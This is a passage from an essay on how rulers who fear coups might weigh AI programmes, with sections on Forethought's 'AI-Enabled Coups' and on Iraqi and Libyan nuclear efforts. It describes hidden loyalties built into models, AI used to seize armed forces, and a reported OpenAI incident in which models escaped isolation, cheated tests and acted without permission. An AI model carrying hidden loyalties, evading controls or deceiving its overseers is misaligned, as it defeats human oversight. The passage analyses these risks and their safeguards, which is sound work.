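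Google denied evading its legal obligations and said its published terms still governed the contract. Amazon denied having any process for getting round a lawful confidentiality order. Israel's finance ministry said the suggestion that it makes companies break the law was baseless, but said that both companies were "bound by stringent contractual obligations".

A contract like this protects a customer against moral objections from the company's leaders and pressure from its employees and shareholders, but not against the government of the country where the company is based. Israeli officials accepted in the documents that their demands "might collide" with American law. If the US government banned a company from serving a particular ruler, the company would probably pay the penalty and stop. Israel was also an attractive customer with a large budget, and a small, isolated dictatorship would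 have much less to bargain with.

Such a ruler could turn to China instead. A Chinese vendor is unlikely to object to mass surveillance, but the ruler would then depend on Beijing's goodwill, and perhaps on foreign technicians with access to his secrets. Beraja and colleagues cite a Wall Street Journal report that Huawei technicians helped African governments spy on political opponents. Such technicians could also tell Beijing whom a ruler is spying on, or help someone else spy on him. But a foreign patron can also want its client to survive, as Moscow did when it imposed its coup-prevention methods on friendly regimes.

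### A model that nobody can withdraw

A ruler who trusts no seller can download an open-weight model and run it on his own computers. The company that published it can't see what he does with it or take it back. The model may refuse some requests, but people with access to its parameters can usually train the refusals out of it. Lower quality is no longer much of an obstacle. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that open models trail closed ones by about four months.

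This makes a national programme harder to justify. A ruler whose engineers were a year behind the leading companies would spend heavily on a worse model than one he could download. His programme would produce a more capable model only if it came within about four months of the frontier and stayed there.

Suppose that F is what the best available system is worth to the ruler for a particular kind of internal control, and O is what the best open-weight model is worth to him for the same task. Let q be the chance that a supplier refuses him, and C the extra cost of his own programme. If he buys the best system and falls back on the open model when refused, he can expect (1 − q) × F + q × O. If he builds his own, and it is as good as anyone's, he gets F − C. Building is better only if

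q × (F − O) > C.

If C is 3 and F is 10, in invented units, the decision to build depends heavily on O, the value of an open model. For checking officials' bank records, O might be 9, so even a ruler certain to be refused would gain only 1 from building, which is less than the cost of 3. For a task so difficult that O was only 2, a 50 per cent chance of refusal would make building worth 4, which is more than the cost. The threat of refusal therefore matters much less than the gap between F and O, and four months of general progress won't make much difference to most surveillance.

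Rulers who use open models still need storage and processors. Unit 8200 had some of the best engineers in Israel and still went to Microsoft, because it needed somewhere to keep and process the calls. A determined state should be able to provide the storage itself, since 400 hard drives of 20 terabytes each would hold the whole 8,000-terabyte archive, without backups. Transcribing and searching as many as a million new calls an hour is harder and takes many processors, which most countries import. A foreign government that wanted to limit a ruler's surveillance might therefore have more success withholding chips than models.

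Companies could also stop publishing their best models. The ruler would keep his copy, which would read messages as well as before but fall further behind newer models each year. That could matter if his enemies used newer systems to break into his. He would also have to trust that nobody had hidden anything in the model before publishing it, which is difficult to check even with access to the parameters.

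Berger thinks that if companies often cut off security agencies, the agencies may stop relying on private companies, especially foreign ones. Most agencies could do this without building frontier AI, by owning a data centre, keeping their data in their own country and running a model that someone else had trained.

### Which kinds of control need frontier AI

The table lists each kind of internal control, with a judgement on whether it needs frontier AI and what a foreign supplier could most easily withhold.

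| Use | Needs frontier AI? | What a supplier could withhold |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying people by their faces | No | Cameras and software, though many companies sell them |
| Recording and searching calls and messages | No | Cloud services and chips |
| Comparing officials' financial records | No | Very little |
| Attacking from remotely operated drones | No | Aircraft, parts and contractors |
| Investigating thousands of weak leads about possible plotters | Perhaps | The newest models |
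| Commanding many armed machines without generals | Probably | The newest models and permission to use them this way |

Even a ruler who wanted to investigate thousands of possible plotters might only have to wait for an open model that could do the work. If a closed model could do it today, and open models stayed about four months behind closed ones, an open model should be able to do it before long. He would need his own programme only if he couldn't wait, or if companies stopped publishing models that good.

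Replacing generals is different because responsible suppliers would have the most reason to refuse, as Anthropic did over fully autonomous weapons. A ruler would also be reluctant to let a foreign company's model command his army. An open-weight model might eventually be good enough, but he would be trusting his life to a system that strangers had trained. That worry could lead him to want a programme he controlled well before he could tell whether machines could command an army.

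For the other uses, he mainly needs permission to keep buying and running ordinary tools, so his attitude to a settlement would depend partly on whether it let him do so.

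## AI developers as a new threat to the ruler

A ruler who develops his own AI avoids the risk that a foreign company will cut off his access, but he has to trust its developers. If their software controls his armed machines or advises his generals, they may be better placed than any officer to remove him.

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), published by Forethought, a research institute that studies advanced AI, examines how a small group, or even one person, could use AI to take over a country. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar wrote the paper. They use "coup" broadly, to include presidents who illegally free themselves from courts and parliaments, and company executives who seize a government. They consider AI far more capable than any available in April 2025, which would surpass the best human experts at planning, persuasion, hacking and weapons design.

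"AI-Enabled Coups: How a Small Group Could Use AI to Seize Power" identifies three risk factors: AI workforces that obey a single leader, loyalties hidden inside AI systems, and exclusive access to the most powerful capabilities. A ruler would want the obedient workforce for himself, but hidden loyalties and exclusive access could help the people who build or run the systems overthrow him.

### A workforce that obeys one leader

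A ruler could use obedient AI throughout the state as well as in the security forces. Forethought points out that civil servants can delay an order, refuse it or tell the press about it, and that a leader who replaced them with AI would remove this check. He could also enforce laws only against his opponents, including laws that governments now mostly leave unenforced for lack of staff. Once he was secure, he could replace even the allies who had helped him.

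Those allies might foresee this. In Svolik's account, their threat to rebel protects their share of power, and an obedient AI workforce would permanently end that threat. Generals and party leaders would therefore have a reason to move against the ruler before that workforce was ready. De Bruin found that creating new security forces makes coup attempts more likely, and a plan to automate the army could alarm officers much more than a new militia does.

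Elected leaders could use such a workforce too. In one of Forethought's scenarios, a popular president orders AI systems for the whole executive branch and demands that they put his directives first. In another, the armed forces hurriedly buy robots during a crisis and train them to obey both the law and the head of state, but nobody decides what they should do when the two conflict. Either leader might ask for obedient machines only because he wants his policies carried out, without planning a coup.

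Davidson discussed the American case in episode 46 of AXRP, a podcast about AI risk. American soldiers are strongly committed to the Constitution and expect their colleagues to be as well, so a president could not count on their help in seizing power. Robots would have whatever commitments their programmers gave them. Davidson thinks the Constitution was meant to prevent a president from having an army loyal only to him, but he isn't confident that its wording would rule out such an army of robots.

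He considers the danger greater in China and Russia, whose leaders have already removed most of the limits on their power and could probably force the adoption of AI loyal to them. He mainly hopes that others in those countries who still have some power will recognise the danger in time. In China, they would include the members of the Politburo, who have as much reason as any democrat to question whom the AI will obey.

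### Loyalties hidden inside the machines

An AI system with a hidden loyalty would appear to serve its owner while working for someone else. It might pass every test and follow every order for years, then change sides when a particular person told it to. Researchers have already trained models that conceal a goal until they have a chance to act on it. But according to Forethought, this deception was still basic and easy to discover in 2025, and building it in took enough work that colleagues would probably notice.

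Forethought expects both obstacles to shrink as AI takes over AI development. The head of a laboratory could tell the AI systems doing his research to build a hidden loyalty into the next generation of models, which would then do the same to the generation after it. Eventually a descendant of the first model might help design the army's drones. In Forethought's fictional example, the director of an American government project builds an obedient AI workforce in this way, and nobody outside the project has AI good enough to detect what he has done. When the president tries to escalate a conflict abroad, the director surrounds the White House with robots.

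This kind of plot would escape most of rulers' methods of detecting coups. Saddam Hussein's agencies relied on plotters having to recruit other people, any of whom might talk. A developer whose AI did all the work would not need to recruit anyone. The developer would also take over the armed forces intact, without the losses that McMahon and Slantchev argue help to deter soldiers from rebelling.

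Davidson told AXRP that a developer could never be sure a hidden loyalty would stay hidden. Someone might keep an old copy of the model and discover the loyalty years later with a better test, or find suspicious material in the training records. He added that an army would use hundreds of different AI systems in different machines, and contractors would check many of the designs, so a company might be unable to control them all. A head of state has an easier task because he can openly demand loyal machines and claim a right to them.

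### When only a few people have the best AI

An AI company could threaten a ruler even if none of its software ran his army. Forethought expects the number of frontier developers to shrink as costs rise, and thinks the first company to automate its own research could leave the others far behind. If AI became as efficient as the human brain, a company might be able to run millions or billions of copies of its AI by 2030. Companies already use new models internally for months before releasing them. If AI replaced most of their researchers, only a few executives or officials might have access to the strongest systems, and outsiders might not know how strong those systems were.

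These people could use their advantage to break into the ruler's armed machines, disable some and take over the rest. They could also secretly design and manufacture their own drones, if AI and robots did the work that now takes thousands of people. Or they could tamper with an AI system that officers relied on for advice, so that it told all of them at once that a coup had already succeeded.

The last method needs the least new technology, and it resembles how many coups have worked. On AXRP, Davidson summarises the political scientist Naunihal Singh's argument that officers mostly want to be on the winning side, so plotters try to convince them that the outcome is already settled. Plotters have often done this by seizing a radio station and announcing their victory. A trusted AI adviser might be more convincing than a radio announcement, because it could give each officer reasons suited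 to his position.

There is little historical evidence that companies would try any of this. Davidson knows of no arms manufacturer that has used its own weapons to stage a coup. He suggests this is because soldiers have to operate the weapons, and because governments buy from several manufacturers, which would have to conspire. Both obstacles could disappear if weapons became autonomous and a single company dominated AI. Wagner, a company with its own soldiers, did mutiny when it was about to lose its independence.

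### Engineers in the place of officers

Engineers present the ruler with the same guardianship dilemma as officers, since anyone able to build machines that protect him could also build machines that remove him. Engineers may be harder to replace than officers. The Chinese leadership soon replaced General Xu in 1989, but a ruler who dismissed the few people who understood his AI system might be unable to run it safely, and he could not be certain whether they had hidden anything in it.

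Forethought proposes three groups of safeguards. First, companies and governments should set rules, for example that AI must obey the law, refuse to help anyone insert a hidden loyalty into a model, and never put enough military machines for a coup under one person's command. Second, they should enforce those rules with technical measures, including independent audits of models and their training data, and security strict enough to stop even a chief executive from tampering. Third, companies should share information about their strongest systems, and often access to them, with other groups such as auditors, legislators and their own employees.

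A dictator would welcome some of these safeguards, such as audits of his developers and security against their executives. He could accept a rule that AI must obey the law, since he can change the law to require obedience to him. But he would probably refuse to share command of the machines or to give other people the access he wanted for himself. Forethought doesn't expect leaders to welcome every limit. It hopes that powerful people will agree to strong protections while none of them knows who will be in a position to seize power, but a sitting dictator already has a fair idea of who that will be.

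Several of the technical measures resemble coup-proofing. Forethought recommends giving different teams responsibility for different stages of development, so that no one team can alter a model unnoticed. Davidson told AXRP that the people who train a model should not see the tests other staff will run on it, because they could train it to pass. A laboratory can also compute a digital fingerprint from a finished model's parameters and keep copies of the fingerprint in several places. If anyone later changes the model, its fingerprint will no longer match those copies. This protects the ruler from later tampering, but not from whoever trained the model.

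Forethought also advises armed forces to buy AI from several independent suppliers, much as rulers have divided their armies. Whether this would protect a ruler depends on whether the loyal machines would resist a coup. Suppose, for illustration, that each supplier has a 5 per cent chance of having built in a hidden loyalty to someone else. A ruler with one supplier faces a 5 per cent risk. If he buys equal numbers of machines from three suppliers and the loyal ones stand idle, any disloyal supplier can overthrow him, and the risk rises to about 14 per cent. If the loyal machines resist, so that a coup needs two of the three suppliers, the risk falls to about 0.7 per cent, even assuming that any two disloyal suppliers would work together.

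Many of a ruler's machines could realistically stand idle during a coup. Davidson told AXRP that secret control of 10 per cent of an automated army might be enough to seize power if the other 90 per cent did nothing. Counterbalancing would then fail, since in De Bruin's account it depends on some forces resisting. A ruler could program his machines to fight one another if some rebelled, but a false alarm might then start a battle in his capital. Buying from separate suppliers would not protect him either if they all used the same company's AI to design their products.

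An independent programme makes it harder for a ruler to guard against his AI developers. Few countries could afford more than one frontier laboratory, and Forethought warns that a single national project would be especially dangerous. No other laboratory in the country would have AI good enough to check its work, and every system the government used would have the same weaknesses. A ruler who set up two rival laboratories would have to divide his chips and best engineers between them, and would probably fall further behind foreign companies.

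The danger from a ruler's own engineers therefore counts against an independent programme. In the earlier example of a task that open models did badly, a 50 per cent chance of refusal made building worth 1 unit more than it cost. If the ruler put the added danger at more than 1 unit, he would do better to buy.

### Would the machines obey anyone?

The argument so far depends on machines being loyal to whoever trains them, but events at OpenAI in 2026 suggest that even a leading developer can't yet guarantee this. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that during internal security tests in July, the company's models got round the controls meant to isolate them and broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, taking actions that no person had directed. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI had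 missed several warning signs.

In September OpenAI shelved the release of another model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Internal tests had found it more deceptive than its predecessor and too ready to carry out tasks without the user's permission, according to a Reuters report published by CNA, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*.

Neither event was treason. The models in July were mostly trying to do well in their tests by cheating, and OpenAI had deliberately run them with weaker safeguards than it gives its public products. There is no sign that they were serving a rival of OpenAI's managers. But a ruler needs more than an armed force that serves no one else. It must also stay within its orders and report honestly on what it has done, and the two models failed in these respects.

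In the July incident, OpenAI took weeks to recognise the danger, even though it had access to its own models and strong reason to want to know what they were doing. A ruler's inspectors would probably find it harder to uncover a loyalty that a developer had hidden on purpose.

Unreliable machines might give a ruler some protection, because plotters could not rely on them either. Daniel Filan, the host of AXRP, put a version of this argument to Davidson. An executive who had given an AI a hidden loyalty to himself would know that such systems can deceive people, and should worry that it was deceiving him too. Even if he were 95 per cent sure of its loyalty, he would be taking a one in 20 chance of handing the country to a machine that nobody controlled. Executives of AI companies already live comfortably, so they might not think the risk worth taking.

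Davidson replied that the executive could check the model with tests it had never been trained to pass. He also expects developers to be able to build in a hidden loyalty before AI can hide goals of its own, because a large research effort can work out how to fool an inspector more easily than a model can on the spot. But he accepted that companies that took the danger seriously would hesitate. They would also hesitate to put their AI into the armed forces quickly, which a coup of this kind would probably require.

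### How China's leaders have treated technology companies

China's leaders have shown how they deal with business people who become very powerful. In October 2020 Jack Ma, the founder of the online retailer Alibaba and the country's best-known entrepreneur, criticised financial regulators in a speech in Shanghai. Less than two weeks later, the authorities halted the stock market launch of Ant Group, the payments and lending company he controlled. The launch had been expected to raise more than $34 billion, which would have made it the largest in history. Ma then disappeared from public view for about three months. In April 2021 regulators fined Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan (about $2.8 billion) for abusing its market position, and in January 2023 Ma gave up control of Ant.

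Regulators also had ordinary reasons to act. Ant arranged a huge number of loans but left banks with most of the risk, and competition authorities in other countries were investigating their own large technology companies at the time, so it is hard to tell how far the leadership saw Ma as a political rival. But the case showed other entrepreneurs that money and fame would not protect them if they publicly challenged the state.

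The Chinese government has been more protective, and perhaps more possessive, of its AI experts. In early 2025 it told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid travelling to the United States, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed by Taipei Times (2025). Officials feared that the travellers might reveal secrets about China's progress, or that Washington might have them detained as bargaining chips, as had happened to a Huawei executive in Canada. GZERO Media's *China warns AI executives over US travel* reports that officials in Beijing, Shanghai and Zhejiang province issued warnings but no formal ban. A few weeks earlier, Xi had met industry leaders and urged them to keep a "sense of national duty".

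Neither reported reason for the warnings concerns a threat to Xi from inside China. But keeping researchers at home could make them easier to control by removing some of the outside prospects that, in Zakharov's model, make able subordinates less loyal. The restrictions might also make talented people resentful or persuade them to leave before the rules tighten.

China's leaders could discipline Jack Ma because the state had police and courts that did not depend on him. A company whose AI ran those police and courts would be much harder to punish. A ruler who worried about this would want to bring AI companies under control early, while he could still do without them. Seizing them would not solve the problem, because he would still need someone to run them. An official in charge of the country's only frontier laboratory could be as dangerous to him as its founder.

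### Whether rulers would give up AI they can't control

The physicist Max Tegmark, who campaigns for limits on advanced AI, thinks self-interest should lead rulers to stop it before it becomes uncontrollable. He argues that the Chinese Communist Party would lose power if a Chinese company built AI that nobody could control, and so would the American government if an American company did. Each should therefore forbid such AI at home, even without a treaty, and they would then share an interest in preventing everyone else from building it. Tegmark thinks they haven't yet forbidden it because their leaders don't understand the danger, and he blames people who falsely assure them that engineers will learn to control such systems in time.

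This argument should appeal even to a dictator, because it relies only on a ruler's self-interest. It also fits how rulers have guarded against their own soldiers, since many have accepted a weaker army to make a coup less likely.

However, a ruler may overestimate his control. Davidson told AXRP that a president would be unwise to put an AI system in command of a robot army if he knew it was unreliable, but might do so if he wrongly believed it was loyal. Rulers are especially likely to make this mistake because their subordinates have reasons to tell them what they want to hear. An engineer who has promised his ruler a loyal machine may not want to report that it failed a test.

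A ruler may also fear a rival's programme more than his own. Let u be the chance that he loses power because his own AI escapes control, r the chance that a rival country builds such AI even if he doesn't, and k the chance that he then loses power as a result. If having his own AI would fully protect him from the rival's, he is safer without it only if

u > r × k.

With u at 30 per cent, r at 80 per cent and k at 50 per cent, the ruler faces a 40 per cent risk if he holds back and a 30 per cent risk if he builds. He therefore builds, even though he understands the danger. If an agreement with reliable inspections reduced r to 10 per cent, the risk of holding back would fall to 5 per cent, and he would sign. But if his engineers had persuaded him that u was only 3 per cent, he would build even with such an agreement on offer.

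This calculation leaves out everything a ruler might gain from AI. It also assumes that his own system would protect him completely, which makes building one look more attractive. But a rival's uncontrollable AI might harm him even if he had built one too, which would strengthen Tegmark's case.

Tegmark's argument applies only to AI that nobody can control. If engineers learned to make powerful systems reliably obedient, rulers would have less to fear from the machines and more to gain from an army that never refused an order, but they would still have to worry about whose orders it obeyed. A settlement that limited frontier AI everywhere would also reduce that worry, by preventing any company or official in the country from getting far ahead of a ruler's own security services. A ruler might therefore accept it if he trusted his engineers less than he trusted the inspectors, but not if he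 expected to have exclusive access himself.

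## Weapons programmes in Iraq and Libya under rulers who feared coups

Several rulers have had to choose between pursuing nuclear weapons and accepting a deal to give up the effort, a choice no ruler has yet faced over a frontier AI programme. Saddam Hussein of Iraq and Muammar Gaddafi of Libya both spent years seeking a bomb while guarding against coups by their own officers, but neither built one. Saddam lost his programme after the Gulf War of 1991, and Gaddafi renounced his in December 2003 as part of a rapprochement with the United States and Britain.

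### Which dictators seek nuclear weapons

For years most statistical studies found that dictatorships were no more likely than democracies to pursue nuclear weapons. Way and Weeks (2012) argued in *Making it Personal*, a draft of an article published in 2014, that these studies had lumped together very different dictatorships. They expected personalist regimes to be more likely than other regimes to pursue nuclear weapons.

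Rulers who fear coups may seek nuclear weapons partly because of the guardianship dilemma, in which an army strong enough to defend a ruler against other countries is also strong enough to overthrow him. Saddam feared a coup so much that he restricted communication even between senior officers, which made it almost impossible for his commanders to plan, coordinate their units or hold basic exercises. A nuclear programme gives the new military power to scientists instead of soldiers, so a ruler can deter foreign attack without making a coup easier. Foreign governments would also hesitate to secretly undermine him, because his weapons might fall into worse hands if the regime collapsed.

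Way and Weeks add that a personalist ruler has few colleagues who can stop him from spending heavily on a bomb or enduring sanctions for it. Many such rulers are also vain and may see a bomb as proof of their greatness.

Way and Weeks's study covers 1946 to 2009. For the years up to 1999, they scored each regime on eight questions, such as whether the leader personally controlled the security forces and whether he had disrupted the normal military hierarchy or created new forces loyal to himself. Some of these questions concern coup-proofing, so the score partly measures it. Researchers disagree about when some nuclear programmes began and ended, so Way and Weeks ran their tests with two sets of dates, one compiled by Singh and Way and the other by Jo and Gartzke.

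| Measure | Singh and Way's dates | Jo and Gartzke's dates |
|---|---|---|
| Share of years in which personalist regimes were pursuing a bomb | 7% | 5.4% |
| The same share for all other regimes | 2.1% | 2.7% |
| Odds that a personalist regime was pursuing a bomb, as a multiple of the odds for others | 4.95 | 6.11 |
| Yearly risk that a personalist regime would start a programme, as a multiple of the risk for others | 2.5 to 3.0 | 2.4 to 3.2 |

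The odds in the third row are the chance that a regime was pursuing a bomb divided by the chance that it wasn't. Way and Weeks adjusted them for each country's wealth, military and industrial resources and number of neighbours, and excluded countries with economies too small for a serious attempt. They did not adjust their main results for how often a country had been in conflict. Personalist rulers get into more conflicts, so this adjustment could have hidden part of the effect they wanted to measure. The result held when they added measures of conflict as a check, and when they dropped North Korea, Iran, Iraq and Libya in turn.

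A ruler who tries and fails for decades, as Gaddafi did, adds many years to the first row. The last row avoids this problem by counting only the start of each programme, but it relies on just 17 starts in one set of dates and 15 in the other. Four of its eight underlying estimates are not statistically significant at the usual 5 per cent level. The published article, *Making It Personal* (Way and Weeks 2014), also concludes that personalist regimes are substantially more likely to pursue nuclear weapons.

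Dictatorships run by a party or a junta did not differ clearly from democracies, so the pattern seems to depend on personal rule and not on dictatorship in general. Personalist rulers may have sought the bomb because they feared a coup, but they also faced fewer constraints and perhaps had larger egos, and the data can't separate these explanations. Personalist regimes also spent at least 93 per cent of their years not pursuing a bomb, so the motive, whatever it was, seldom led them to seek one.

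### Rulers who need the world economy

Gaddafi was as dominant when he renounced nuclear weapons as when he was seeking them, so personal rule can't explain why a ruler changes his mind about them. The political scientist Etel Solingen looks instead at how rulers and their supporters plan to stay in power.

Solingen (1994), in *The Political Economy of Nuclear Restraint*, reviewed the Korean peninsula, South Asia, the Middle East and Latin America, and found that coalitions pursuing economic liberalisation were more likely to accept regional limits on nuclear weapons than nationalist or religiously radical coalitions that wanted to keep their economies closed. She developed the argument in *Nuclear Logics* (2007) and restates it in *Author's Response*. The costs and damaged reputation that a nuclear programme brings do more harm to a government that relies on foreign trade and investment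 for growth than to one that relies on self-sufficiency, state and military industries and nationalism. The second kind of government can also use the programme to stir up national pride.

The two rulers fit these categories imperfectly. Both sought nuclear weapons while trying to make their economies less dependent on oil, and during the 1990s Gaddafi pursued both a bomb and a return to the world economy. A ruler may also choose his economic and weapons policies together, which makes it hard to say that one caused the other.

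If Solingen is right, a guaranteed share of AI wealth would appeal most to a ruler whose supporters already profit from dealing with other countries. But a share paid directly to the government would also suit some inward-looking rulers, who could spend it on their generals and keep the economy closed. These rulers would be more likely to object if the settlement required open markets, which could enrich people who did not depend on them.

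### Saddam Hussein and his scientists

After Israeli aircraft destroyed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981, Saddam ordered his scientists to start a weapons programme. In *Unclear Physics* (2016), the political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer reconstructs this programme and Libya's from documents and interviews with scientists and former officials. She summarises her findings in two articles on the political science website Good Authority, *Why some dictators are more likely to get nuclear weapons* (2016) and *Why North Korea succeeded at getting nuclear weapons* (2018).

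Saddam treated his scientists much better than his officers. The scientists had privileges and almost unlimited money, even when the economy was struggling. When members of his Baath Party tried to force non-members out of the programme, he overruled them. He also told the scientists to use methods they could master themselves and to avoid foreign help, which might expose the programme. The methods were old and inefficient but began to work after several years of trial and error.

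He still couldn't tell how well the programme was going, because its leaders hid serious failures and delays from him. Braut-Hegghammer found that he realised this but had no organisation capable of checking their work. He had deliberately fragmented the state, and its rival agencies couldn't judge whether a method of enriching uranium would work, though they might catch an officer plotting. The scientists didn't always know what he wanted either, and joked that they were doing "unclear physics".

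Saddam's son-in-law, Hussein Kamel, oversaw the weapons programmes and looked for sensitive technology abroad against Saddam's orders. By then the Iraqi scientists had learned enough from their own failures to make good use of it. Braut-Hegghammer thinks Iraq would most probably have had nuclear weapons by the mid-to-late 1990s if Saddam had not invaded Kuwait in 1990 and brought on a war with the United States and its allies. Economic troubles apparently drove him to invade at a particularly sensitive moment for the programme, which suggests that a ruler can badly want a strategic weapon and still put other dangers first.

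### Why Iraq couldn't prove it had disarmed

After the war, the United Nations kept sanctions on Iraq and sent inspectors to make sure it gave up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. According to the Belfer Center's *Cheater's Dilemma*, an account of a seminar by Braut-Hegghammer, the regime secretly destroyed its weapons in the summer of 1991 and ended the programmes soon afterwards. Because it had destroyed them without witnesses, it could not easily prove they were gone.

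According to Braut-Hegghammer's *Cheater's Dilemma* (2020), the sanctions would then stay if Saddam's government went on denying everything about its old programmes, but revealing more would confirm that it had been lying and make other countries less willing to lift them. The government would have found it easier to be honest if it had been promised a reward for doing so.

In August 1995 Hussein Kamel, the relative Saddam had put in charge of his most sensitive programmes, fled to Jordan and began telling foreign officials what he knew. He became the regime's most damaging defector. That month Saddam ordered his officials to cooperate fully with the inspectors, but they continued to act as if they had something to hide.

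Braut-Hegghammer attributes much of this trouble to what economists call principal-agent problems, in which a leader can't fully control or observe the people acting for him. An official who had hidden documents on orders for four years might reasonably wonder whether the new order was a test. Let p be the chance that the order is sincere, L the punishment for holding back a document if it is, and K the punishment for handing one over if it isn't. The official is better off handing it over only if

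p × L > (1 − p) × K.

Suppose he is 90 per cent sure that the order is sincere, and expects a punishment of 2 for withholding the document and 30 for revealing a secret that the ruler wanted to keep. His expected punishment is then 1.8 if he withholds the document and 3 if he hands it over, so he hides it even though he thinks his ruler is probably telling the truth. The numbers are invented, but Saddam's punishments for disloyalty were severe enough to make even a small doubt matter.

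Saddam's divided institutions probably made it harder for Iraq to show that it had disarmed. Agencies that kept secrets from one another would have struggled to compile a complete and accurate account, even if everyone had wanted to. American officials took the gaps and evasions as evidence of hidden weapons. Although Saddam had given up his weapons, the sanctions remained in place and a US-led coalition invaded in March 2003.

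### Why Libya's programme failed

Gaddafi began seeking nuclear weapons in 1970, according to Way and Weeks. Libya had plenty of oil money but few scientists, so he bought equipment abroad, notably from the network of the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan. The network sold the Libyans old machines that they struggled to operate.

Gaddafi's fear of opposition helped create the programme's shortage of qualified staff. He regarded scientific and technical higher education as a source of dissent and did not want to fund it, so there were few suitable graduates to hire. The programme had to compete for them with the oil industry, and it paid badly. Unlike Saddam, Gaddafi gave nuclear scientists no special protection, and they had to do military service like everyone else. Some staff took second jobs, and others stayed away because they disliked the commute. The regime did not seem to notice that laboratories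 stood empty while the programme was supposed to be growing.

Foreign staff did not reliably make up for this shortage. When Egypt and Libya fought a brief war in 1977, Egyptians working in Libya's nuclear programme effectively went on strike for better conditions.

Saddam had fragmented Iraq's institutions, while Gaddafi had dismantled Libya's in pursuit of what he called a "stateless state". This left him with fewer officials who might challenge him and almost nobody who could run a large technical project. The regime had also never agreed on whether it needed nuclear weapons. Throughout the 1990s, Gaddafi kept the programme going while offering to give it up for better relations with the United States.

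### What Gaddafi gained and why he fell

The two governments accepted a version of that offer in December 2003. Two months earlier, Western officials had stopped a ship carrying parts for Libyan centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, so Gaddafi had reason to think his programme was no longer secret. The United States lifted most of its sanctions in 2004 and restored full diplomatic relations two years later. The United Nations had already lifted its sanctions in September 2003, after Libya agreed to compensate the families of people killed in the 1988 Lockerbie bombing, so that relief did not result from the nuclear deal.

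Gaddafi had therefore gained a lot by giving up a failing programme. The deal also addressed some of his problems at home, where he had to balance rival factions and was increasingly worried about opposition. But it did not oblige the United States or Britain to keep him in power.

In February 2011 Libyans rose against Muammar Gaddafi. The next month a coalition, soon under NATO command, began bombing his forces, and rebels killed him in October. Braut-Hegghammer reports that North Korean officials frequently point to his fall. The Wilson Center, a research institute in Washington, warns that other authoritarian leaders may now have a personal interest in keeping their nuclear programmes, since two dictators who ended theirs lost their regimes and their lives.

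Gaddafi's fall shows that the governments which rewarded him for disarming would still help his domestic enemies, but not that he would have survived if he had refused the deal. In *Why Saddam and Gaddafi Failed to get the Bomb*, Braut-Hegghammer (2016) thinks other states would have been much more reluctant to bomb a nuclear-armed Libya. But Libya had failed to build a weapon in 33 years, and there was little reason to expect it to succeed in the eight years between the deal and Gaddafi's fall.

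Suppose that keeping the programme would have given Gaddafi a 10 per cent chance of a working bomb by 2011, and that a bomb would have cut his chance of falling in the uprising from 90 per cent to 50 per cent by keeping NATO out. The programme would have made his fall only 4 percentage points less likely. Keeping it would also have meant eight more years of American sanctions and some risk of an attack like the one on Iraq. Even a working bomb would not have stopped the protests or made his soldiers more loyal.

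Other rulers responded differently to the danger of an American attack. According to a report from FFI (2014), Norway's defence research institute, three programmes changed direction in 2003: North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty, Iran halted parts of its programme and accepted stricter inspections, and Libya gave up its programme. North Korea announced its withdrawal in January, two months before the invasion of Iraq, so the invasion could not have caused it, though the threat of one might have. Such pressure can lead a ruler either to settle or to arm himself faster, depending partly on how close he is to having a weapon.

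### Coup-proofing and complex projects

The failures of Iraq and Libya fit a wider decline in the success of nuclear weapons projects. In *Achieving Nuclear Ambitions*, Hymans lists 17 countries that launched a dedicated effort to build a bomb. All seven projects begun before 1970 succeeded, taking about seven years on average. Of the ten begun since, only three had succeeded when he wrote, taking about 17 years on average, and Iran's was unfinished.

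Technology doesn't easily explain why later nuclear weapons programmes took longer. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain finished quickly when nuclear energy was new. By the time later countries tried to build a weapon, the basic science was much better known, and most of them had already run a research reactor for years. Hymans blames management. He argues that scientists do demanding work well when leaders respect their professional judgement, but that rulers in countries with weak institutions can easily interfere, and often do.

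Coup-proofing encourages the same faults because it favours loyal managers over competent ones and leaves nobody able to audit a large project. After India tested a nuclear explosive in 1974, Yugoslavia's Josip Broz Tito ordered his generals to produce one, but they never did.

The decline may have other causes. The countries best able to build a bomb may have done so first. The Non-Proliferation Treaty came into force in 1970, and suppliers later tightened controls on nuclear exports. Hymans accepts that the treaty, alliances, military threats and money each explain part of the pattern, but he doesn't think they explain all of it.

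Some of the most dominant rulers of the twentieth century also built bombs quickly. Way and Weeks count both Stalin and Mao as personalist, yet Stalin's project took four years and Mao's nine. According to a Carnegie Endowment review of Hymans's book, Mao gave the work high priority and left it to Nie Rongzhen, a gifted organiser who was free to draw on his scientists' patriotism and professional pride. Stalin's personal rule had not destroyed the Soviet Union's highly developed bureaucracy. A ruler can evidently dominate his colleagues without ruining every organisation beneath them.

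North Korea is the hardest case for Hymans to explain, because it built nuclear weapons despite being poor, isolated and under one family's personal control. Braut-Hegghammer gives three reasons for its success. Kim Jong Un made nuclear weapons and missiles his main goal. He purged other institutions but protected scientists, gave them better food and new apartments, hired them on merit and tolerated failed tests. North Korea had also been developing its own nuclear expertise since the 1960s, so it got more out of foreign technology than Libya could.

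Kim Jong Un's management can't explain the first North Korean bomb, however, because he came to power in late 2011, after the country had held tests in 2006 and 2009 under his father. Hymans counts the 2006 test as a failure and dates the start of the project to 1980, so by his count the first bomb took 29 years. That fits his argument that weak institutions slow a project down, although this one still succeeded. The better treatment of scientists probably helps explain the later progress with long-range missiles.

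Foreign governments also gave North Korea time to build a bomb. 38 North's *Why North Korea Got the Bomb (And Iran Did Not, for Now)* (2026) argues that the main difference between the two countries was how willing their neighbours were to risk war. In 1994 South Korea's president, Kim Young-sam, pleaded with the United States not to strike North Korea's nuclear facilities because he feared a war would kill countless people. Israel, by contrast, bombed reactors in Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007, and attacked Iran in 2025 and 2026 despite the prospect of heavy retaliation.

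This explanation seems weaker for the two rulers in this section. Saddam ordered his weapons programme after the Israeli attack of 1981, and the Gulf War and the inspections ended it ten years later. The United States bombed Libya in 1986, but the Libyan nuclear programme was failing mainly for lack of capable staff. Foreign force can stop a project that might otherwise work, but a project can also fail through bad management alone.

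### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

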